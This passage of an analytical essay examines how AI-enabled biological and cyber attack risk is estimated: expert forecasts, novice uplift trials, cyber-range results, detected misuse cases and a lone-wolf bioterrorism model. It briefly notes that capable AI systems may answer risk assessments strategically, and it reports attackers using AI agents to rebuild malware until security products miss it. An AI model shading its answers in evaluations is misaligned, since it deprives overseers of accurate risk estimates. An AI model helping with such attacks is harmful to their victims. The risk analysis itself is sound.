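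An ambiguous sentence had changed the starting point by more than a factor of three. Human experts can misread a question too, and rerunning a human panel takes far longer than rerunning a simulated one. It would therefore be useful to test questions on simulated experts before paying people to answer them.

Using AI systems as the main source of estimates is harder to justify. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the system making the estimate is the same kind as the one being assessed and may share its blind spots. More capable systems may also recognise when they are part of a risk assessment and answer strategically. Human reviewers can catch an absurd number, but they are less likely to notice if all the numbers are somewhat too low.

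### Forecasts of an epidemic

There is much less data on biological attacks than on ransomware, so estimates of the risk of biological attacks depend even more on judgement. The largest survey of experts on this risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI systems gained certain abilities.

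| Assumption | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.3% figure was the experts' ordinary forecast for 2028, so it includes the effect of whatever AI they expected by then and is not quite the risk without AI. Under the safeguards, companies would keep their most capable models closed and protect them against jailbreaks (tricks that get around a model's refusals), and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They were told to assume the measures were in place, so their answers are not evidence that anyone will adopt them.

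Most of the participants, whose judgement the risk estimates depended on, did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants expected.

A 2026 follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found an error in the opposite direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks, some using only the internet and others also using AI models from mid-2025. The table gives the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three tasks.

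| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. The two studies suggest that experts underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions about laboratory work and overestimated how much those answers would help a beginner do the work.

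Neither surprise had much effect on the forecasts of an epidemic. Before they knew the trial's result, participants in the follow-up gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028. By then AI had met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two panels had different members, and the new one may have expected better safeguards or decided that the test mattered less than people had thought. Still, it is hard to know how far to trust a conditional forecast when the condition is met and the next panel gives the same number as before.

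After they learned the result, 65 of the 77 participants answered again. Thirty left their forecast of an outbreak unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. That is a sensible response to a single trial of models that newer ones have since surpassed. Forecasts in the first survey varied widely. A quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The forecasts moved considerably closer together once participants had seen the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

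### Narrow questions or one broad question?

SaferAI's experts answered dozens of narrow questions, and a model multiplied the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about the final harm. Researchers disagree about which approach better estimates the total.

The argument for asking experts to estimate the total directly is that they can consider factors a model leaves out. If AI makes extortion more profitable, more criminals will take it up. As losses grow, firms will spend more on defence, the easiest victims will run out, and governments may step in. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software. Any of these could change the total several times over. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models omit the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it. In the extortion example from the start, if higher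 profits attracted 200 groups instead of 120, the yearly loss would be $14.4 million instead of $8.6 million.

When experts answer directly, they could also use everything known about a particular AI system, including how it behaves in realistic tests. In its questions, SaferAI describes a system only by the hardest benchmark task it can solve, which may be a poor guide to what criminals could do with a new and unusual system.

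Defenders of narrow questions reply that experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to interpret them the same way. If experts are asked to estimate next year's total damage from AI-assisted crime, one may think of teenagers sending fake invoices and another of a state shutting down a port. Their estimates will then differ even if they agree about both threats. Narrow answers also show where the risk comes from, which a single total does not.

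The reply is that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modeller has decided that without asking them. This seems to me the strongest point in the dispute, but it supports asking experts about the model's structure as well, not abandoning the steps.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge some drawbacks of narrow questions. Splitting a step into smaller ones requires specifying particular routes, and attackers may use others that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also picture different methods when they estimate neighbouring steps, so the combined result may describe an attack that could not happen. More steps also mean more possible correlations between them. Jackson and colleagues note that five factors have ten possible pairs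 and ten factors have 45. Most current models assume that the factors are uncorrelated, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

The existing evidence doesn't settle which way of asking is better. The textbook *Uncertain Judgements* cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 as evidence that people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, but none of them concerned AI or criminals who adapt. The experiment with the car that would not start suggests a danger in breaking problems down, because people who work from a list of causes tend to forget any that are missing. Neither the SaferAI study nor the Forecasting Research Institute's compared the two ways of asking.

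A fair comparison between direct forecasts and modelled estimates would need a harm that happens often and that someone counts consistently, such as ransomware claims at a group of insurers. Researchers could give perhaps 60 experts the same information and divide them at random into two groups. One group would forecast next year's total losses directly. The other would estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss per attack, and a model fixed in advance would calculate the total. The researchers would publish both sets of forecasts and the scoring rule before the year began. They would need to repeat this for several kinds of attack and several years, because either method could get a single total right by luck.

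This would show which method predicts losses better, but not which one better estimates the part that AI causes, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. To test that, the two groups could forecast the results of trials that give some participants an AI system and others none. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for such trials in cybersecurity. Even if one method clearly did better in cybersecurity, it might do worse on pandemics, where the experts have much less experience to draw on.

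An easier test could start with the next panel. The organisers could ask each expert to estimate the total before asking the narrow questions, then compare that estimate with the total the model calculates from the same expert's answers. If the two differ by a factor of ten, either the expert has made a mistake or the model has left something out, and the organisers can ask the expert which.

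## How well can AI's help to an attacker be measured?

The experts on these panels had to guess at uplift, but researchers can partly measure it. The table ranks five kinds of evidence about uplift by their distance from real harm, with the most distant at the top.

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Answers to set questions | A person who has to plan and do something |
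| Trial on written plans | Quality of plans written with and without AI | Carrying out the plan |
| Laboratory trial | Practical work done with and without AI | Getting materials, dangerous agents, an attack |
| Simulated cyber attack | How far an AI system gets in a practice network | Real targets and people defending them |
| Observed misuse | What real attackers did with AI | What they would have done without it |

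Evidence from further down the table also has disadvantages. Researchers can easily repeat a knowledge test on each new model, but they cannot repeat a real attack or control its conditions.

### Test questions

The best-known knowledge test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, on which OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists in 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. In the version for AI models, each question lists several statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55% and 61% unaided.

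A model's own test score does not show how well a beginner can do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several tests, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score.

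The study had eight sets of tasks, some of which went to a second group of 47 people who could program. Across all eight sets, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was actually about 3.5 times as high.

The novices often did worse than the models they were using. On a test of molecular biology they scored 25% with AI, while the best model scored 49% alone. AI didn't help on one long virology exercise, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without it. The researchers suspect that giving both groups the key scientific paper removed the need to search for information, where AI would have been most useful. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI helps with such tasks.

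### Written plans

A trial on written plans comes closer to what an attacker would do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored much higher and had far fewer critical failures. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to *Human uplift trials* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared.

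In 2026, Anthropic set a harder task to test Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the ten using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using Opus 4.6. They had four days to do the work and the later groups had three, which may explain the difference, but groups of ten can also differ by chance.

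Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best ones had two critical failures. Unless someone finds and corrects the errors, a protocol with two critical failures is as unworkable as one with seven, so the averages are hard to translate into risk. A fall in the average from 6.6 to 4.3 critical failures could bring an attacker much closer to success, or hardly any closer if the remaining errors are the hardest to notice. Anthropic stresses that even with a perfect protocol, there would be a large gap between writing it and carrying it out.

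### A trial in a laboratory

The largest published test of that gap is the trial whose result the forecasters failed to predict, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

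The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals but no methods, so they had to work out the steps and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculate that a trial with so few successes would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore counts against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one.

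Smaller steps gave more information. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days earlier on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62.

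The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, and choosing an analysis this late can favour a positive result. Other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates, which reduces this concern. The estimate is still only suggestive, and it averages over tasks on which AI helped to very different degrees.

### Why good answers did not lead to finished work

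AI helped novices beat experts on a virology test but didn't noticeably help them complete laboratory work. Both findings can be right, partly because mistakes do more damage in a laboratory. A wrong test answer affects the score for only one question, but a wrong DNA sequence can spoil all the work that depends on it. The AI models in Active Site's trial often gave wrong sequences and materials for molecular cloning, one of the core tasks. Participants with AI sent their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

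A beginner may not recognise such a mistake. The test questions also describe the problem in an expert's terms, whereas someone at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong and then describe it. A photograph might have helped, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

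The participants may also have used AI badly. They had four hours of training, and those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial could therefore understate how much AI would help someone with more practice. The organisers had arranged for models without the usual safety filters, so safeguards don't explain the weak result.

Part of the difference comes from the starting points. Novices scored 5.1% on the virology test without AI, so their score could in principle have risen almost twentyfold. More than half of the participants could grow cells without AI, so the success rate on that task could not have doubled. A ratio from one task is therefore a poor guide to the ratio on a task with a different starting point.

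A risk model should therefore apply each result only to the step it tested. Applying the gain on the virology test to a laboratory step would probably exaggerate the risk, while applying the laboratory result to planning would probably understate it. Some steps have not been measured. Hong and colleagues, for example, left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, notes that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than making the pathogen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a nerve agent it had made, but could have killed hundreds if it had released the agent as it first planned.

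Researchers cannot close this gap completely, because making components of a biological weapon to test whether AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times.

### Multiplying an uncertain ratio

Uncertainty about each task compounds quickly when a risk model multiplies the chances of success on several tasks. If an attack needs four laboratory tasks and AI changes the chance of success on each by the same ratio, the rounded estimate from Active Site's trial and the two ends of its range give very different results for the whole attack.

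| Ratio for one task | Ratio for four tasks |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.3 |
| 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.62 | 47 |

On these figures, AI could make the whole attack anywhere from about a third as likely to succeed to 47 times as likely. This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real attack. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so AI can multiply the success rate by 2.62 only on a task that people complete at most 38% of the time without it. If people complete each of the four tasks 38% of the time without AI, the attack becomes 47 times as likely to succeed only if AI makes success certain on all four.

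The calculation also assumes that one ratio holds for every task. If AI's help on one task were unrelated to its help on the next, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the range would be roughly 1 to 14. The truth is probably between these two cases, since the AI system and the user stay the same but the tasks differ. Reporting only the 3.8 would hide both the uncertainty and the assumption that produced it.

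### Where an attack costs the most

Cyber attacks are easier to study because researchers can run them on practice systems without endangering anyone. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose measuring how much AI reduces the time, money and skill an attack takes. They argue that the main danger is AI help with bottlenecks, the stages that are slow, expensive or dependent on rare skills.

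Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work: 70 to find an unknown flaw in some software, 20 to move through the victim's network and 10 to write deceptive messages. An AI system that writes perfect messages instantly saves 10 hours. One that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 35 hours, although it may look less impressive in a demonstration.

The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. Their basket is seven common types of attack, which they chose with the help of more than 12,000 records of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks. To find which stages of these attacks are bottlenecks, they studied data on past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. They then picked test tasks for the bottleneck stages. The tests are supposed to measure how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its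 user needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. Together, these measurements should show how much AI lowers the cost of the seven types of attack.

This suits a risk model better than a plain test score, because attackers who spend less on each attempt can make more of them. Converting scores into costs is the difficult part. When Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model solved 11 of 50 tasks, including 40% of those about avoiding detection and 6.25% of those about exploiting flaws. These percentages don't measure how many hours a criminal group would save, particularly if someone has to check which attempts failed. The researchers acknowledge that putting a cost on each stage is subjective and depends on context.

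The scores are also out of date. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and it could use only 30 commands per task. The method is likely to stay useful longer than these results if someone keeps updating the tests and the basket.

### Practice networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI system must carry out a whole sequence of attack steps, unlike the separate exercises in Cybench. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs one called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates they would take a person 20 hours.

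In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the cyber range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had failed. The same report put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at three of ten on The Last Ones, up from the two of ten in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

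A single success shows that a model can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it will. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from three to six could therefore be due to chance, although the first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

The ranges are also easier than most real targets. The AI system starts with access to the network, no one tries to stop it, and it is not penalised for setting off alarms. For these reasons AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The security company Irregular avoids another artificial feature, planted flaws, by testing models on current commercial software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's new model succeeded on 63% of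 the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests like these measure what an AI system can do alone, which is different from uplift. For someone with no hacking skills, a model that completes all 32 steps supplies almost the whole attack. A team of government hackers could complete the same attack without the model, which would save them perhaps 20 hours. To measure uplift, researchers would need to have people at several skill levels attack the same range with and without AI, preferably with defenders present.

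Some of the tests are also becoming too easy for the models. AISI has six shorter exercises that would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute therefore can't tell from these exercises how much harder a task the model could solve.

### Attackers caught using AI

Evidence of real misuse avoids the problem of artificial conditions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malicious software against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. In another, criminals went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud system in about three hours.

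Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helps attackers by the speed, scale and depth of their operations. It concludes that individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This judgement is reasonable because the investigators know how attackers used to work, but they have no comparison group without AI. Skilled attackers could already break into systems within hours before AI.

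The cases also can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, which are not typical. Even a full list of detected cases would not give a rate, because nobody knows how many went undetected. If a company finds 40 cases, the total is 50 if it catches 80% of all misuse and 1,000 if it catches 4%. When the number of detected cases doubles, attackers may have become twice as active, or the company may have become twice as good at finding them.

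Other attackers use rival companies' systems or open-weight models, so they never appear in Anthropic's records. The most careful attackers are probably the hardest to detect, so the known cases may overrepresent careless attackers. Calculating a rate would also require a count of everyone who attempted an attack, with or without AI, and no such count exists.

A lack of reported misuse is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reports no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. The safeguards may have worked, few attackers may have had access, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

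A company could estimate part of the misuse it misses with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Two teams search the same accounts independently. If one finds 40 cases, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The estimate would be too low because both teams would tend to find the obvious cases, and it would cover only one company's users. It would still be more informative than a list of cases.

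Detected cases can correct a risk model's structure even when they can't be used to estimate a rate. Anthropic's investigators found attackers using AI at every stage from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, so a risk model that only includes help with writing malicious software leaves out much of what attackers use AI for.

### Moving baselines and ageing results

Uplift depends on what attackers could do otherwise, and this changes as other tools improve. In its tests for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic measures Mythos Preview against the tools available in 2023. This fixed baseline captures small improvements that add up over several models, which could be missed by comparing each model only with the last. But it does not show the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of other tools now available. AISI found in July 2026 that the gap between open-weight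 and leading models in its cyber tests was smaller than in 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. A new model can therefore offer a large uplift over the tools of 2023 but pose a much smaller marginal risk, and developers should report both.

Internet-only groups are becoming unrealistic, because few attackers in 2026 would search the web without AI. Active Site had to block AI-written summaries in search engines for its internet-only group, and four of the 76 people in it still admitted to using AI occasionally.

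Laboratory trials also take so long that their results describe old models. In the six months between the end of Active Site's trial and its publication, companies released four leading models with better biological abilities. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, which had been a major obstacle for the participants. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. In June of that year, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Active Site's first trial cannot show whether this is true, because it studied beginners using models from 2025.

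Larger trials would help, and *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urged Anthropic to expand its tests with people. But the closer a trial's tasks are to those needed to cause real harm, the fewer people succeed and the more participants the trial needs. If 6.6% succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. Such a trial would be more than four times the size of Active Site's, and the models tested would again be out of date by the time the results came out.

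Researchers could check more quickly whether an old result still holds by using Active Site's records of what its participants asked the AI models. They could ask each new model the questions that the earlier models got wrong and count how many it now answers correctly. This wouldn't show whether beginners could finish the work, but it would take days instead of months and would show when the laboratory trial most needs repeating.

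## Can the probability of a rare, deliberate attack be estimated?

A laboratory trial can show how many more people could make a virus with AI's help, but not how many of them would want to start an epidemic. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the evidence then available did not support popular fears about AI and biology, and recommended analysing the whole chain from developing a biological agent to deploying it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, analyses this chain for "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people acting without orders from a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

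Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, combines case studies of past plots, expert judgement and reference classes, which are sets of comparable events that someone has counted. In his main scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of people with a STEM degree to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and helps them write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists rates as satisfactory. According to GovAI's web summary, the yearly chance of a lone-wolf epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

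### Checking the headline figures

Dividing 10,000 deaths by the 0.5-percentage-point rise gives 2 million deaths per epidemic, and dividing $120 billion by 10,000 deaths gives $12 million per death. Neither figure matches the full report.

| | Web summary | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% to 0.6% | 0.15% to 1.05% |
| Added deaths per year | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Deaths per epidemic, by division | 2 million | 1.3 million |
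| Deaths per epidemic, as stated | not given | 2.5 million |
| Value per death | $12 million (by division) | $8.75 million |

In the full report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the median estimates of 11 reviewers, and Righetti's own estimates are higher. The value per death comes from the US emergency management agency, but the calculation applies it to deaths worldwide. Using the $3 million that Righetti mentions as a possible global value would lower the estimated yearly damage from about $100 billion to $36 billion.

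The mismatch between 1.3 million and 2.5 million deaths per epidemic matters more. Righetti runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random values for each uncertain factor to obtain a spread of results, and reports the median result as "expected deaths". But an expected value is an average, which a few enormous epidemics can pull far above the median. He gives a range of 0.1 million to 10 million deaths per epidemic. If the distribution is lognormal (so that ten times the median is as likely as a tenth of it), the median is 1 million and the average is about 2.7 million.

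The same applies to the yearly totals. If they are also roughly lognormal, the ranges he reports imply averages about four times the medians, or around 8,000 deaths a year rather than 2,000 without the new AI abilities, and 56,000 rather than 14,000 with them. The model's headline figures therefore probably understate its own expected deaths, whether or not its inputs are accurate.

### From a laboratory result to an epidemic

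The model multiplies six factors:

deaths per year = people × laboratory success × practical success × share who try × chance the outbreak spreads × deaths per epidemic

Righetti estimates the first four separately for three groups of people who could afford the equipment.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
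| Could make it with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Would try with AI, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

These figures give about a 0.8% chance of an attack each year without the new AI abilities. Righetti estimates a 20% chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%, close to the simulation's 0.15%.

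The evidence for the laboratory figures is mixed. For STEM graduates, error rates in surgery and other technical work suggested a success rate of about 0.02%, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1%, and a panel of 12 experts in another study gave 0% to 5%. How long attackers persist explains much of this variation. Righetti estimates that roughly half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so only about 8% of those who work for a month would continue for a year. The median survey respondent gave a graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after twelve. An AI system would therefore have to speed up the work greatly to help typical attackers, who give up early.

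The figures for practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police, are less consistent. Graduates' chance of overcoming them is 50% in the text, 26% in the main tables and 33% in the summary table. The scenario is also supposed to include AI help with these obstacles, but the figures stay the same. Righetti assumes that this help is roughly offset because, once the virus is easier to make, the people who make it are less exceptional and more likely to fail at other steps. That may be right, but it means the second of the scenario's two conditions has no visible effect on the result.

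A trial of STEM graduates would measure only one of the changes in the AI scenario. Making the changes one at a time shows how much the result depends on the others.

| Change, added to those above it | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biology PhDs' success doubles | 0.59% |
| Other people's success rises tenfold | 0.69% |
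| Twice as many people without biology PhDs try | 1.14% |

The measurable change accounts for about a third of the rise. The last step, which adds nearly half, is an assumption. Righetti reasons that more people might attempt an attack if they knew AI made success more likely, so he doubles the rate of attempts. One of his reviewers also considered raising the rate but decided that this would be too speculative. The effect of this step depends on its place in the order, because doubling the number who try without improving anyone's skills would add only 0.04 percentage points. Intent is far more dangerous when people have the skills, which is a good reason to model the two together, but a guess about either one still needs careful scrutiny.

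### How many people want to start an epidemic?

Intent affects the estimated chance of an epidemic more than any other factor. The table shows Righetti's 90% ranges, using the figures for STEM graduates where the groups differ.

| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10 million | 40 million | 4 |
| Laboratory success without new AI | 0.1% | 4% | 40 |
| Practical success | 10% | 70% | 7 |
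| Would try, per million per year | 0.003 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Outbreak spreads | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 0.1 million | 10 million | 100 |

The chance of an epidemic in the AI scenario is 0.3% a year if people without biology PhDs try a tenth as often as Righetti assumes, and about 9% if they try ten times as often. Deaths per epidemic are just as uncertain and affect the death toll just as much, but records of natural epidemics go back to 1600. In a second scenario, where AI also helps find a new virus with pandemic potential, Righetti raises the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million. Yearly deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, although the chance of an epidemic increases only from 1.05% to 1.3%.

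Records of intent are worse than those for epidemics. Righetti compares the motive with that of people who plot to kill US presidents. In his appendix, he counts 32 plots since the Second World War in an average population of 175 million adults, or one plot a year for every 400 million adults (0.0025 per million). In the main text, he gives 32 plots per 400 million and rounds this to 0.1 per million, apparently counting the 32 twice.

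A second comparison contains a smaller error. Righetti assumes two relevant cases in 30 years among 20 million STEM graduates and gives the rate as 0.01 per million, but it should be about 0.003. The two corrected figures are roughly a tenth of the 0.03 he uses. The 0.03 may still be right, because another count in the appendix, of people known to have pursued biological agents since 1993, does give 0.01, and all such records miss attempts that the police stopped quietly or that the plotter abandoned. For the poison ricin, public records show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States this century, while some specialists told Righetti the true number of people intending to use it was above ten. An adjustment that large can hide a thirtyfold arithmetic error, so a plausible final figure does not show that the arithmetic is correct.

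He also had survey answers on intent, but gave them little weight because some seemed absurdly high. Two respondents' answers implied that one person in a thousand would spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon in 2026. Discarding these is sensible, but the analyst must then decide which experts to believe on the question with the least evidence. Transformer reports a similar split in public debate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there may be many people who would kill millions if it were easy. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that people with the skill do not necessarily want to use it. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

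That record provides some evidence about people who have the skills today, but less about the much larger group who might acquire them through AI. Motives can also change quickly. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. An average over earlier decades would have been a poor forecast for that period.

Whether a published virus design would cause an epidemic is also very uncertain. Righetti's 20% estimate combines a 40% chance that a suitable known design exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, which multiply to 16%. He relies heavily on private conversations and withholds details that could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. In the survey, answers on whether a suitable design exists fell into two clusters, so few respondents held a view close to the median.

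Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts also find it difficult to set credible baselines for biology, because data vary between settings and much laboratory skill is hard to write down. Better laboratory trials can reduce that uncertainty, but they will not measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

### What no attacks can show

The absence of a lone-wolf epidemic so far is only weak evidence for one estimate over another. If the yearly chance had been 0.1% for the past 50 years, the chance of seeing none would be 95%. At 0.6%, it would be 74%. Even at 0.6%, it would take about 500 years to reach a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Forecasters cannot learn from feedback that slow, and AI systems would change many times in that period.

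Two analysts can therefore reach very different estimates without events proving either one wrong. Righetti cites two models of nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn's 2006 model used illustrative figures and gave a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that a terrorist group would have to overcome. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each one, its chance of overcoming all 20 is less than one in a million. Bunn's figure covers a decade of attempts, while Mueller's covers a single attempt. This explains only a small part of the gap, which comes mostly from how they divided up the problem and what they assumed about each part.

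Righetti asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters to review his model. They read his draft, estimated each factor, and could then give an overall answer that differed from the model's. Their medians were fairly close to his, but he acknowledges that seeing his reasoning and figures first could have anchored them, which makes the agreement weaker support for the model. Individual answers varied so much that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap. The specialists' median estimates implied that AI would triple the chance of an epidemic, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but raise expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000. Taking the median of each answer separately can produce mismatches like this even if every individual is consistent.

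### Attackers who respond to defences

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a similar exercise on a larger scale, a Bioterrorism Risk Assessment covering 28 biological agents. It used a long event tree, with experts supplying probabilities for the attackers' choices as well as for technical success. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and recommended against using it in that form.

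The reviewers found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. They also found that the models were far more detailed than the available data could support. Righetti's model avoids this second problem because it has only six main factors, which anyone can change in an online version. But the council's most basic objection was that the event tree assigned fixed probabilities to the attacker's choices, whereas terrorists can observe the defences and choose accordingly.

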